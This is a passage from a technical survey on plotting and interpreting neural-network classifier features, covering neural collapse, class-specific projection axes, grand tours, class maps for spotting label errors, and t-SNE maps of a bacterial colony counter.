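All these quantities fell during training. The study plots the disagreement rate for each of the 21 combinations and describes it as tending to zero. It gives no summary figure for the disagreement that remained, so the result is good evidence of a trend but doesn't provide an error rate that could be applied to another network.

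They also plotted this process for a VGG13 network trained on CIFAR-10. The plot shows the weight vectors and centroids of three randomly chosen classes, with twenty samples from each, after 2, 16, 65 and 350 passes through the training data. As training continues, the samples move closer to their class centroids, and each class's weight vector aligns with its centroid. They rotated and rescaled everything to fit three dimensions, and present the plot only as an illustration.

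### Training past zero error, and new samples

The collapse happens mainly in what Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network classifies essentially all its training samples correctly. They marked its start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, and trained for a total of 300 or 350 passes through the training data. A network whose training stops earlier may be just as accurate but have much looser clusters. In their experiments, continuing from zero training error to the end of training raised test accuracy by a median of only 0.35 percentage points. It lowered test accuracy in three of the 21 cases, including DenseNet on ImageNet, which fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

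The measures of spread, length, angle and alignment all describe training samples. New samples often don't gather at the right centroid. The VGG network for ImageNet had a final test accuracy of 50.1%, so it misclassified about half of the test images. If the nearest-centroid rule agrees with the classifier on a misclassified image, that image lies closest to the centroid of a wrong class. When the two rules agree, the plot reflects the classifier's decision, whether or not that decision is correct.

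### When some classes are rarer than others

The symmetry also depends on equal class sizes, which are uncommon outside benchmark datasets. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out what replaces it, using a simplified model that treats the feature vectors as free variables instead of the outputs of a network. Half of the K classes are common and have R times as many samples as the rare ones. With s = √((R + 1)/2), the cosines between weight vectors are

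two common classes: (−2√R + s) / ((K − 2)√R + s)

two rare classes: (R − 7) / (R − 7 + 2K(2 + s))

Both reduce to −1/(K − 1) when R = 1. For ten classes, these formulas and the matching ones for lengths give:

| R | Angle between two common classes | Angle between two rare classes | Weight length, common ÷ rare | Centroid length, common ÷ rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4° | 96.4° | 1 | 1 |
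| 10 | 98.3° | 88.1° | 1.63 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 98.5° | 70.2° | 2.40 | 0.34 |

The weight vectors of the common classes hardly move, while those of the rare classes move closer together. In the limit, the rare-class vectors merge, which is called minority collapse. This happens slowly, and the angle between them is still about 29 degrees at R = 10,000. The lengths matter more for a centroid plot. Common classes have longer weight vectors but shorter centroids, so a weight vector is no longer a fixed multiple of its centroid. The two also no longer point in the same direction. The samples of each class still gather at one point, so tight clusters in a plot don't show that the nearest-centroid rule holds.

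Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested the prediction with ResNet-18 networks on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks came closer to the predicted geometry than to the symmetric one. The fit worsened as the imbalance grew, and the weights fit better than the features.

The angles change if the features are assumed to be non-negative. Many networks end in a step that sets negative features to zero, and *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) adds this restriction to the simplified model. The samples still collapse, but the centroids end up at right angles to each other, with lengths that depend on the class sizes. The weight vectors align with rescaled and centred versions of the centroids. Classes with too few samples collapse altogether and become indistinguishable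 from one another.

With classes of equal size, subtracting the mean of the centroids turns this right-angled arrangement into the usual collapse. For example, the centroids (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are 90 degrees apart before the subtraction and 120 degrees apart after it. Two vectors without negative entries can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so anyone checking a network for neural collapse has to centre the centroids first.

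### Symmetric outputs from lopsided features

One might hope to check for collapse from the logits alone, which are easier to obtain than the features. But stretching the features can leave the logits unchanged, and Beggas gives an example in which perfectly symmetric logits come from a lopsided arrangement. A three-class network without biases gives each class's centroid a logit of 2/3 for its own class and −1/3 for the other two. The example has an adjustable stretch, and setting it to 2 gives:

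| Class | Centroid | Weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.41, 0.20) | (0.35, 0.82) |
| 2 | (−1.41, 0.20) | (−0.35, 0.82) |
| 3 | (0, −0.41) | (0, −1.63) |

The centroids of classes 1 and 2 are 164 degrees apart. The centroid of class 3 is 98 degrees from each of them and much closer to the origin. For a sample at (0.5, 0.1), the logits are 0.26, −0.10 and −0.16, so the network picks class 1. The sample is 0.92 from the centroid of class 1 and 0.71 from that of class 3, so someone choosing the nearest centroid on the plot would pick class 3. The two rules agree at the centroids, and both switch between classes 1 and 3 at the midpoint of the line joining those two centroids. They disagree about samples off to the side of that line. Checking collapsed training samples would never reveal this, because those samples lie at the centroids.

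Singling out the symmetric arrangement takes a further condition, and Beggas proves that minimizing the size of the features and weights is enough. Among all features and weights that give these logits, half the sum of their squared entries is smallest when each weight vector equals its centroid and the angles are all equal. The minimum in this case is 2, while the stretched version gives 4.25. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes roughly toward this minimum, but Beggas does not claim that it brings an ordinary network all the way there.

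A low training loss does not guarantee symmetric logits either. In another of his examples, samples of the three classes have logits proportional to (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2). Every sample is classified correctly, and scaling up the logits brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, but the angles between the three logit vectors stay at 120, 180 and 60 degrees. Accurate classification alone therefore does not imply the symmetry that Papyan and colleagues observed, which results from how certain networks train.

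### Centroid classifiers on large pretrained models

Most large models in current use were not trained to the terminal phase on the classes that someone later plots. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested how well centroids classify in 36 such models without retraining them. They scaled the centroids to length 1 and scored each sample by its dot product with every centroid. This method compares angles, so it is not quite the nearest-centroid rule. They compared the method's accuracy on held-out samples with that of a linear classifier fitted to the same features.

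For language models, the classes were 320 common words from a collection of short children's stories, and the model had to predict either the next word or a masked word.

| Models | Task | Accuracy with centroids, one example | Average advantage of the fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vision | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 85.5% (DINOv3 ViT-7B) | 4.7 points |
| 3 audio | VGGSound, 310 classes | 62.8% (SSLAM) | 8.8 points |
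| 14 language | next word, 320 classes | 56.6% (Qwen3-32B) | 6.3 points |
| 4 language | masked word, 320 classes | 76.7% (RoBERTa-large) | 12.1 points |

The advantage almost vanished for the three vision models trained on ImageNet labels (−0.5 to 1.6 points), but ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points for the vision models trained without labels. One would expect this difference if training on the labels brings weights and centroids together, although the models also differ in other ways.

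Two classifiers with similar accuracy can make different decisions. If each is right 85% of the time, they can disagree on as many as 30% of the samples when they make their mistakes on different ones. The fitted classifier was also a new one, not the model's own final layer. These results therefore support centroids as a good summary of the classes, but don't show whether centroids reproduce any particular model's answers.

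The clusters in these models are far from collapsed. Avidan and colleagues measured the radius of each class, which is the typical distance of its samples from the centroid divided by the centroid's length. In DINOv3 ViT-7B, the radius averaged 1.5, so a typical sample was farther from its centroid than the centroid was from the origin. The radius also explained the errors poorly. Among 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

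Randomly rotating the samples of each class about their own centroid raised the centroid classifier's accuracy from 85.5% to 100%, although the centroids and each sample's distance from its own centroid stayed the same. In the original features, then, samples stray towards the centroids of rival classes much more than they would by chance, and this causes the classifier's mistakes. The rotation changed stored feature vectors, not a running model, so it doesn't test how the model itself reaches an answer. A plot that shows only how far a sample lies from its own centroid leaves out the direction, which decides whether the sample is classified correctly.

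About 14 classes supplied the strongest rival for 90% of a class's samples, and a single class did so for more than half. For leopards, the main rivals were snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. Other rivals were things that tend to appear in the same photograph, such as a plate for king crab and a stage for flute. A plot of a doubtful sample can therefore show only a few classes and still be informative, as long as it includes that sample's own strongest rivals.

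### Tight clusters and failure on new data

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found signs that networks with the compact, well-separated clusters that make a centroid plot easy to read are less reliable on new classes. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many different settings, and all reached at least 99% accuracy in training and 88% to 95% on test images. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognize the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

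Two measures of the CIFAR-10 clusters, effective dimension and effective utility, predicted performance on the new classes much better than CIFAR-10 accuracy did. Networks with lower values on both did worse. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a class spreads out, counting only those that matter for separating it from other classes. Effective utility runs from 0 to 1. It falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate, and approaches 0 as classes shrink to points. A standard neural-collapse score, the within-class spread relative to the spread of the centroids, predicted performance less consistently.

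Chou and colleagues then took 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that the set with the higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other image collections, and made no prediction when the difference was unclear. Of the resulting 126 predictions, 92 (73%) were correct. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. That figure matches 67 of all 180 possible comparisons. Based on their results, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in about 32% of the same 126 comparisons.

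RegNetY-1.6GF showed one of the larger differences between older and newer weights. With the newer weights, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.9%, but its effective dimension fell from 11.1 to 8.6 and its accuracy at identifying aircraft models fell from 42.8% to 25.9%. Some of the newer training recipes include label smoothing, which Kornblith and colleagues had already found to make features less useful for other tasks. The changed geometry may therefore be an effect of the new recipe and not the cause of the drop in aircraft accuracy.

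The pattern failed for the largest vision transformer, ViT-H/14, where only one of nine predictions was right. It also did not extend to blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original classes, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. High dimension is not good in itself, since untrained networks have it too. The measures help to choose between networks of similar accuracy, but they describe whole networks, so they can't show which individual prediction will fail.

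### Measuring agreement before reading the plot

One can test whether a centroid plot reflects a particular network's decisions by computing the centroids from training samples, finding the nearest centroid to each held-out sample using all the features, and counting how often that centroid's class matches the classifier's answer. The test samples must be held out because a network can place its training samples almost exactly on their centroids and still classify points between the centroids by a rule other than nearest centroid. Repeating the count with distances measured in the two-dimensional plot shows how much the projection adds to the disagreement.

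A high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement on misclassified samples, which matters if the plot is meant to explain mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 held-out images wrong, and the nearest centroid gives a different class from the classifier for 30 of the 1,000. Agreement is 97% overall, but if all 30 disagreements are among the 50 errors, it is only 40% on the images the plot is meant to explain. The rate should therefore be calculated separately for misclassified samples and, when class sizes are unequal, for samples from rare classes. Where agreement is low, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors is still the right axis, because it gives the log-odds whether or not the network has collapsed.

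## Class-specific axes and class maps: inspecting single misclassified samples

The difference between two weight vectors is the right axis once someone knows which two classes to compare. A person reviewing a classifier's mistakes often doesn't know this yet, and perhaps has only an image labelled "cat" that the network classifies as something else. Two groups of statisticians designed plots for this situation. One gave each class its own axis, so that any two classes can be plotted against each other. The other plotted each sample by how strongly the classifier's output favors another class and how far the sample lies from its labelled class.

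### Three candidates for a class axis

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, wanted to see how commonly confused classes lie relative to each other at successive layers of a network. PCA on all ten classes at once drew them on top of one another, and running a new PCA for every subset of classes was a nuisance. They therefore looked for one direction per class. After subtracting the overall mean from every feature vector, they considered three candidates, each scaled to length 1:

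- the class mean
- the leading uncentred direction, along which the squared coordinates of the class's samples, measured from the overall mean, add up to the most
- the first principal component of the class alone, along which its samples vary most around their own mean

Hoyt and Owen used the within-class principal component, which can miss the difference between classes. Suppose class A has the samples (3, 2), (3, 0) and (3, −2), class B has (−3, 2), (−3, 0) and (−3, −2), and the overall mean is at the origin. The mean of A lies on the horizontal axis. The squared coordinates of A add up to 27 horizontally and 8 vertically, so its leading uncentred direction is also horizontal. But the samples within each class differ only vertically, so both classes have a vertical principal component. A plot along these axes would put the two classes exactly on top of each other, although the horizontal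 coordinate separates them perfectly. Hoyt and Owen acknowledge that their vectors describe the main direction of spread inside each class, not the differences between class means.

The choice works much better when a class stretches away from the overall mean. If the samples of A were (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0), all three candidate axes would be horizontal. The choice would work badly in a fully collapsed network, because the samples of a class would have almost no spread and the axis would follow whatever noise remained.

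The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so Hoyt and Owen oriented each axis to give the class mean a larger coordinate than the overall mean. They plotted every sample's coordinate on one class axis against its coordinate on another. Two class axes need not be perpendicular, so distances in the plot can differ from distances in the plane that contains the axes.

### Cars, trucks and comets

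Hoyt and Owen's first network was a VGG image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. On the test images, it confused cats and dogs most often, but it also misclassified 19 of 1,000 cars as trucks and 26 of 1,000 trucks as cars. Hoyt and Owen followed the car and truck classes through the network's layers, which they numbered up to 60.

In the early layers, the car and truck axes were almost parallel, so the points lay close to a diagonal line. By layer 18 the axes were nearly perpendicular, but the car and truck points still overlapped a lot. The two classes had begun to separate by layer 30, though trucks still tended to have positive values on the car axis. By layer 46 those values were negative. Planes and ships stayed near zero on both axes throughout.

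Hoyt and Owen conclude that the layers in between push cars and trucks apart, and they suggest that the network treats classes that are hard to separate almost as opposites. Under neural collapse, every pair of ten class centroids is about 96 degrees apart once the overall mean is subtracted. Each class should therefore have a slightly negative value on every other class's axis, so such a value alone is not evidence for their suggestion. Angles well above 96 degrees, or a clear difference between trucks and planes on the car axis, are better evidence. Hoyt and Owen report both, but give no figures for the angles.

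The clusters also differed from the round ones that neural collapse predicts. In the later layers each class formed a long ellipsoid that reached from its outer corner back towards the origin. In moving views the ten classes looked like comets pointing away from a shared core. On test images the tails overlapped near that core, while on training images they stopped short of it. Papyan and colleagues' result concerns training samples after long training past zero error, so this does not refute it. Hoyt and Owen used weights someone else had trained and don't report how far training had gone. The shape still helps in reading a single image, because an image at the head of a comet has a long feature vector in its class's direction, while one in the tail has little that favours any class.

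A sample in the head of a comet can still be misclassified. Hoyt and Owen also drew each layer with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together. Cats and dogs stayed connected in these maps up to layer 56. They separated in the map of the network's final outputs, but some cats sat at one end of the dog cluster. Hoyt and Owen inspected these images and found that the network had misclassified them with high confidence.

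### Two kinds of bag

The second network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the ten clothing classes of Fashion-MNIST. Up to layer 49, the t-SNE maps showed test images of bags as two separate clusters. One contained purses, whose handles or straps stand well above the bag. The other contained both clutches, which have no strap, and satchels, whose straps lie close against the bag. The clusters touched by about layer 91 and had merged by layer 163 or 173, near the end of the network.

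Training does not reward a network for telling purses from clutches, so later layers can draw them together. This doesn't hurt accuracy, since the network classified 983 of 1,000 bags correctly. But a plot of only the last layer would show one ordinary class.

The within-class axis suits this problem because a class with two subgroups often varies most between them. A histogram of the bags along their own axis had two peaks by layer 27. At the last layer the peaks almost touched, but the images at the two ends were still clearly different kinds of bag, so some of the distinction remained even though t-SNE had merged them into one cluster. The within-class axis for sandals also separated flat from high-heeled ones, which the t-SNE maps did not split into clear groups. The histogram for trousers had only one peak.

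Position along the axis doesn't always measure how typical an image is of its class, although Hoyt and Owen describe it as a ranking from most to least typical. If purses lie at one end of the axis for bags and clutches at the other, an image can rank low and still be a good example of a bag.

A split inside a class can also come from wrong labels. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a tool for browsing a network's activations, showed two clusters among 50 ImageNet images labelled "tiger cat", one of which consisted of tigers. The two kinds of bag produce a similar plot, so telling wrong labels from real variation within a class requires looking at the images.

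### Tours: plots that move

Ten classes give 45 pairs of axes. Instead of printing 45 plots, one can animate the projection so that the view turns smoothly from one pair of axes to the next, which statisticians call a tour. Every frame is a linear projection, and points that overlap by accident in one frame separate in another.

A grand tour chooses its views at random and, given enough time, comes close to every possible one. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, applied it to the class probabilities of small image classifiers, with one axis for each class. An image with a probability of 1 for sneaker lands on the end of the sneaker axis, and one split evenly between sneaker and sandal lands halfway between the ends of those two axes. The user can also drag the ends of the axes to change the view.

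When the ends of three axes are arranged as a triangle, the plot shows whether a network confuses two classes or all three. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST mostly lay along the edges of their triangle, so the trained network's confusion was usually between two of the three. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of theirs, so the network often confused all three. A t-SNE map of the same footwear showed separate clusters and hid the confusion.

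Li, Zhao and Scheidegger also altered 89 images of the digit 8 until a network classified them as 0. In the plot of probabilities, the altered images appeared among the real zeros. One layer earlier, in the plot of logits, they formed a separate group near the boundary between the two classes. Softmax compresses such differences into probabilities near 1 that look alike, so a misclassified sample with a probability near 1 is worth checking in the logits as well.

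Random tours are slow to reach a useful view of many classes. When Hoyt and Owen toured the space spanned by their ten class axes at random, they saw the comets but learned little about how particular classes were related. They learned more from a fixed route through chosen pairs, such as plane and truck, then car and truck. For each frame, they removed the second axis's component along the first, which made the view a perpendicular projection. Trucks and planes then appeared as comets at right angles, while the trucks bent towards the cars.

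Hoyt and Owen call these guided tours, but Claude and Cook's software guide, *Tour types*, uses that term more narrowly, for tours that search for views with ever higher scores on some measure, such as the separation between classes. By the guide's definitions, Hoyt and Owen's tours are planned tours, because they follow a route fixed in advance.

### The two axes of a class map

A tour still shows thousands of points at once. In *Class maps for visualizing classification results*, Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2021) reduce each sample to two numbers, both defined relative to its labeled class. They draw one map per class, showing only the samples with that label.

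The vertical axis is the probability of the alternative class, or PAC. If p(given) is the classifier's probability for the class on the label and p(alt) is its highest probability for any other class, then

PAC = p(alt) / (p(given) + p(alt))

A PAC near 0 means that the classifier gives the labeled class a much higher probability than any other class. Above 0.5, another class is more probable than the labeled one. In a neural classifier with a softmax output, PAC depends only on the log-odds of the most probable other class against the labeled class. The height of a point is therefore its position along the difference between those two classes' weight vectors, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. That other class can change from sample to sample, so two points at the same height may be positioned along different directions. In the three-class example used earlier, the sample (1, 0.5, 0) has probabilities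 of 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. If its label is B, its PAC is 0.73.

The horizontal axis is farness. It starts from a distance D(i, g) between sample i and class g, and converts it into the share of the class that lies at least as close:

farness(i, g) = P[D(x, g) ≤ D(i, g)], where x is a random member of class g

A farness of 0.99 means that about 99% of the class lies no farther out than the sample. If a sample's farness exceeds a cutoff (0.99 by default) for every class, not just its labeled class, the map marks it as an outlier with a black border.

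The distance depends on the classifier, because the map should reflect what that classifier treats as far:

| Classifier | Distance from sample i to class g |
|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis, which models each class as an elliptical cloud | Mahalanobis distance to the class mean, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the class |
| k-nearest neighbours, which lets the k closest samples vote | Median of the k smallest distances to members of g, divided by the typical value of this median within g |
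| Support vector machine, which finds a boundary with a wide margin | Combination of the distance within the space that the class spans and the distance from that space |
| Neural network | Mahalanobis distance computed from the logits |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sample is from the class mean relative to the spread of the class in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1 within a class, a sample 3 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 1, while a sample 3 units away along the second has a distance of 3.

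A follow-up by Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2021), *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers*, gives the version for neural networks. It computes farness from the logits, so farness can change even when the probabilities don't. For example, the samples (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 10) have the same PAC, but the second has logits that are all 10 higher, which can put it far from every class. However, in a network with many features and few classes, nearly all invisible directions leave the logits unchanged too, so an image that is unusual only in those directions gets an ordinary farness.

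### Reading a map of flower buds

Raymaekers and colleagues explain the map with data from a pear orchard, where the task was to tell flower buds from branches, bud scales and the supports that hold up the trees. The data contain 550 observations with six measurements each. Discriminant analysis classified 355 of the 363 buds correctly. They marked five points on the bud map:

| Point | PAC | Farness from buds | Class chosen | Interpretation |
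|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | About 0 | Ordinary | Bud | Typical bud |
| b | High | Ordinary | Scale | Lies where buds and scales overlap |
| c | About 0.5 | Ordinary | Nearly a tie | Borderline case |
| d | High | High | Support | Possible label error |
| e | Low | High, also from the other classes | Bud | Outlier |

A list of errors would include b and d but not e, and would not distinguish b from d. For both b and d, the classifier strongly favours another class over the label. But b is no farther from the centre of the buds than many correctly classified buds are, so its position gives little reason to doubt its label. Point d lies far from the buds and fits the supports, so its label is the first one to check. The classifier gets e right, but none of the four classes describes it well, and its low PAC would not have shown this.

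We can't look at d in the orchard data to settle the question. In another of their examples, Raymaekers and colleagues classified 804 sweets by their nutritional values. One product labelled as a pudding had a high PAC and a high farness, and the classifier predicted that it was a cake. On the shop's website, it looked like a small chocolate cake.

### How often a suspicious label is wrong

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw found a clearer case in the CIFAR-10 test images, which they classified with 94% accuracy using a ResNet-56. The image with the highest PAC in the cat class showed a frog and also had a very high farness.

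Most suspicious images are not like this. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ranked test images by the gap between the classifier's probability for the label and its highest probability for another class, which is close to ranking them by PAC. They flagged 275 CIFAR-10 images as probable errors and showed each to five people. For only 54 images (20%), fewer than three people accepted the original label, and for only 18 of those, a majority agreed on the class that the algorithm had proposed. On ImageNet, 54% of the flagged images they checked were confirmed as errors. A ResNet-56 with 94% accuracy misclassifies about 600 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the 54 confirmed label errors could account for at most about 9% of its misclassifications.

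High farness narrows the search for mislabeled samples, but a sample with high farness can still have the correct label. In the airplane map, three correctly labeled seaplanes had a PAC above 0.5 because the network classified them as ships, and two of the three lay far from every class.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw noticed that high PAC and high farness tended to occur together in the airplane and cat maps. They infer that the network's errors come more from unusual images than from unreliable labels. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because PAC and farness are both computed from the same ten logits. An image the network confidently assigns to another class has logits typical of that class, so it will nearly always be far from its own class. The images far from all ten classes support their inference better.

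Class maps also work poorly on training data when a network has memorised its labels. ResNet-56 classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, so no training image had a PAC above 0.5, even if its label was wrong. Raymaekers and colleagues saw the same problem with book reviews. A glowing review labelled "negative" had the highest PAC among the negative training reviews, but the classifier had learned the wrong label and still predicted it. Searching training data for wrong labels therefore requires predictions from a model that was not trained on those samples.

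### Mixing variance with the classifier's scores

Class maps give up the picture of the feature space, and PCA keeps a picture that may have nothing to do with the decision. Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, proposed a compromise called principal covariates classification. It chooses map axes that minimise

α ‖X − X P Pᵀ‖² + (1 − α) ‖Z − X P Q‖²

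X holds the features of all samples, and Z holds the classifier's scores for each class. P turns features into map coordinates, and Q predicts the scores from those coordinates. The left term measures the error in reconstructing the features from the map, and the right term measures the error in predicting the scores. At α = 1, only the left term has any weight, and the method is ordinary PCA. As α approaches 0, the map is fitted almost entirely to the scores.

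Suppose that two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, and that the classifier's score is the second feature. The first axis shows whichever feature has the larger value of α times its variance plus (1 − α) times the variance in the scores that it explains. This value is 4α for the first feature and α + (1 − α) = 1 for the second. The first axis therefore shows the feature the classifier ignores when α is above 0.25, and the feature it uses when α is below 0.25.

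For two classes, Jorgensen and colleagues recommend a small value such as 0.05. One axis then follows the decision almost exactly, and the other can show how samples differ in ways that don't affect the decision. Linear discriminant analysis, the standard method for finding axes that separate classes, gives only one axis for two classes. With more classes, two axes may be too few. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a linear classifier reached 92% accuracy with all the pixels, but the two-dimensional map separated the digits much less well than UMAP, a nonlinear method similar to t-SNE.

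They tested the method mainly on chemistry data, not on the internal features of deep networks. On one task with sulphur compounds, a classifier fitted to the two map coordinates was 77% accurate, compared with 73% for discriminant analysis and 48% for PCA. The test set had 52 compounds, so the classifier got two more right than discriminant analysis and about 15 more than PCA.

### The frog in three plots

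The designs would treat the frog labelled "cat" differently. It would probably land near zero on both Hoyt and Owen's cat and dog axes, as planes and ships did on the car and truck axes. That would suggest it is neither animal, but someone would have to try the frog axis to find out where it belongs. The class map selects the rival class automatically and puts the image in the corner where label errors tend to be, but it reduces every way of being unlike a cat to a single distance. A map made with Jorgensen and colleagues' method, restricted to cats and frogs, should place the image on the frog side of the boundary. The map's second axis could show which other images this one resembles.

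Each plot would help someone find the frog picture, but Raymaekers and Rousseeuw learned that it shows a frog by opening the file. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) also distinguishes finding a sample from identifying what it shows, for maps in which a sample's label differs from that of most of its neighbours. The mismatch doesn't show which class is correct, and sometimes both are defensible, so the method checks the original content separately for evidence of each class.

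On the MNIST digits, Raymaekers and colleagues found that 104 ones the classifier had taken for twos lay close together on the map. The explanation again came from the images, most of which had a horizontal stroke at the bottom, as many twos do. Jorgensen and colleagues listed toxic and non-toxic molecules that were close together on their map, and found that some pairs differed only by a small chemical group or a fluorine atom. Because they paired the molecules by measured toxicity rather than by the classifier's predictions, the pairs show where the classes meet but not that the classifier responds to the fluorine.

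One can also plot PAC against a property chosen in advance. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw did this for the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images and found that brighter images tended to have a lower PAC. This trend over 10,000 images doesn't explain the PAC of any single image, and brightness may only accompany something else that matters. The water under the seaplanes may explain more specifically why the network classified them as ships. One could test this by painting out the water and running the classifier again, but Raymaekers and Rousseeuw do not report trying it.

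## t-SNE and UMAP maps of a classifier's features

t-SNE and UMAP, the best-known methods for mapping high-dimensional data, take the distances between samples and search for a two-dimensional arrangement that keeps near neighbours together. A sample's position therefore depends on all the other samples in the plot. Projections and class maps instead place each sample by a fixed formula, so one can say what a position means, which t-SNE and UMAP maps don't allow.

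### How t-SNE draws a map

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It begins by turning distances in feature space into probabilities. For a sample i with feature vector h_i, the probability of choosing sample j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over all samples except i. The width σ_i controls how fast the probability falls with distance. If a sample has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, a width of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and a width of 2 gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

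Users set the widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that share the probability. t-SNE then finds the width for each sample that produces this perplexity. If k neighbours are equally likely and the rest have zero probability, the perplexity is k. In the example, it is 1.7 at the smaller width and 2.8 at the larger one. Samples in crowded regions get small widths and isolated samples get large ones, so a tight class and a loose class can take up similar areas on the map. To get one number, p_ij, for each pair, t-SNE averages the probabilities from i to j and from j to i, then scales the results so that all pairs together add up to 1.

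In the plane, where sample i has position y_i, the similarity of a pair is

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / (the same quantity summed over all pairs)

The function t-SNE uses to measure similarity in the plane has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly at long distances. An older method, SNE, used a bell curve in the plane as well as in the original feature space. Similarity falls to a hundredth of its maximum when two points are about 3 units apart under a bell curve of width 1, but about 10 units apart under the t-SNE formula. A plane has much less room than a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the heavy tail eases the crowding by letting moderately distant samples move far apart.

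Finally, t-SNE moves the points to minimise the divergence between the two sets of numbers:

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Separating true neighbours on the map adds a lot to this sum, because their p_ij is large and their q_ij becomes small. Pairs that are far apart in feature space have a tiny p_ij, so their exact distance on the map matters little. The search proceeds in small steps, in which p_ij pulls each pair together and q_ij pushes it apart. Programs usually strengthen the pull at first, often by a factor of 12, which is called early exaggeration. The search ends at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small move improves, and a different start can lead to a different map.

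UMAP, introduced in 2018, first builds a graph that links each sample to its k nearest neighbours. It then arranges the points on the map so that a similar graph built from them matches the original, and measures the mismatch by cross-entropy (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*). In UMAP, k plays much the same role as perplexity does in t-SNE.

t-SNE and UMAP don't use the classifier's weights, so a gap on the map isn't necessarily a decision boundary. A gap means that few samples have features in between, whereas a decision boundary is where two classes have equal logits. A boundary can run through the middle of a dense cluster, and a gap can separate two groups that the classifier labels the same, like the two kinds of bag in Hoyt and Owen's maps. t-SNE can also place two samples far apart when they differ only along an invisible direction.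 People colour the points by label or prediction after the layout is finished.

### One classifier at five perplexities

In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) studied MicrobiaNet, a small image classifier that helps laboratories count bacterial colonies on culture plates. It sorts a picture of one clump into one of seven classes, six for counts of one to six colonies and an outlier class for bubbles, dust and dirt. It often miscounts clumps of three or more colonies.

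They drew t-SNE maps of the penultimate features, 500 numbers per image, at perplexities of 2, 5, 30, 50 and 100. At all five settings, single colonies, pairs and outliers had clusters of their own, while clumps of three to six overlapped so much that they almost formed a single cluster. The network's F1 scores on validation images, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1, follow the same division:

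| Class | Share of images | F1 score | On the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colony | 50% | 0.96 | Own cluster |
| Two | 19% | 0.82 | Own cluster |
| Outlier | 4% | 0.83 | Own cluster |
| Three | 13% | 0.66 | Overlapping |
| Four | 6% | 0.43 | Overlapping |
| Five | 3% | 0.32 | Overlapping |
| Six | 4% | 0.63 | Overlapping |

The overlap appears at very different perplexities, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. PCA plots of the network's final outputs showed the same grouping, which is stronger support because PCA works differently from t-SNE.

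The network may still be able to tell apart clumps that overlap on the map. In another of the study's five random data splits, it confused three colonies with six, or six with three, in only 3 of 928 validation images. Most of its mistakes were off by one. Of 191 clumps of five, it labelled 82 as four, 53 as six and only 27 correctly. Samples that look like one cluster can therefore be ordered by number of colonies, and plotting them along the direction from the three-colony centroid to the six-colony centroid would be a better way to look for that order.

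Zheng and colleagues concluded that most of the errors come from clumps that look alike, not from the uneven class sizes that MicrobiaNet's designers had suspected. They first cut every class in the training set to 571 images. The overlap remained, and the average F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.76, but this drop reflects both the balancing and the loss of more than three quarters of the training images. Merging the four overlapping classes was more informative. A network retrained with the merged class scored 0.92, while the original network scored 0.91 when its predictions were merged afterwards. The original network had already learned to separate these clumps from everything else, but it could not count reliably within the group.

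### The same map from strong and weak clusters

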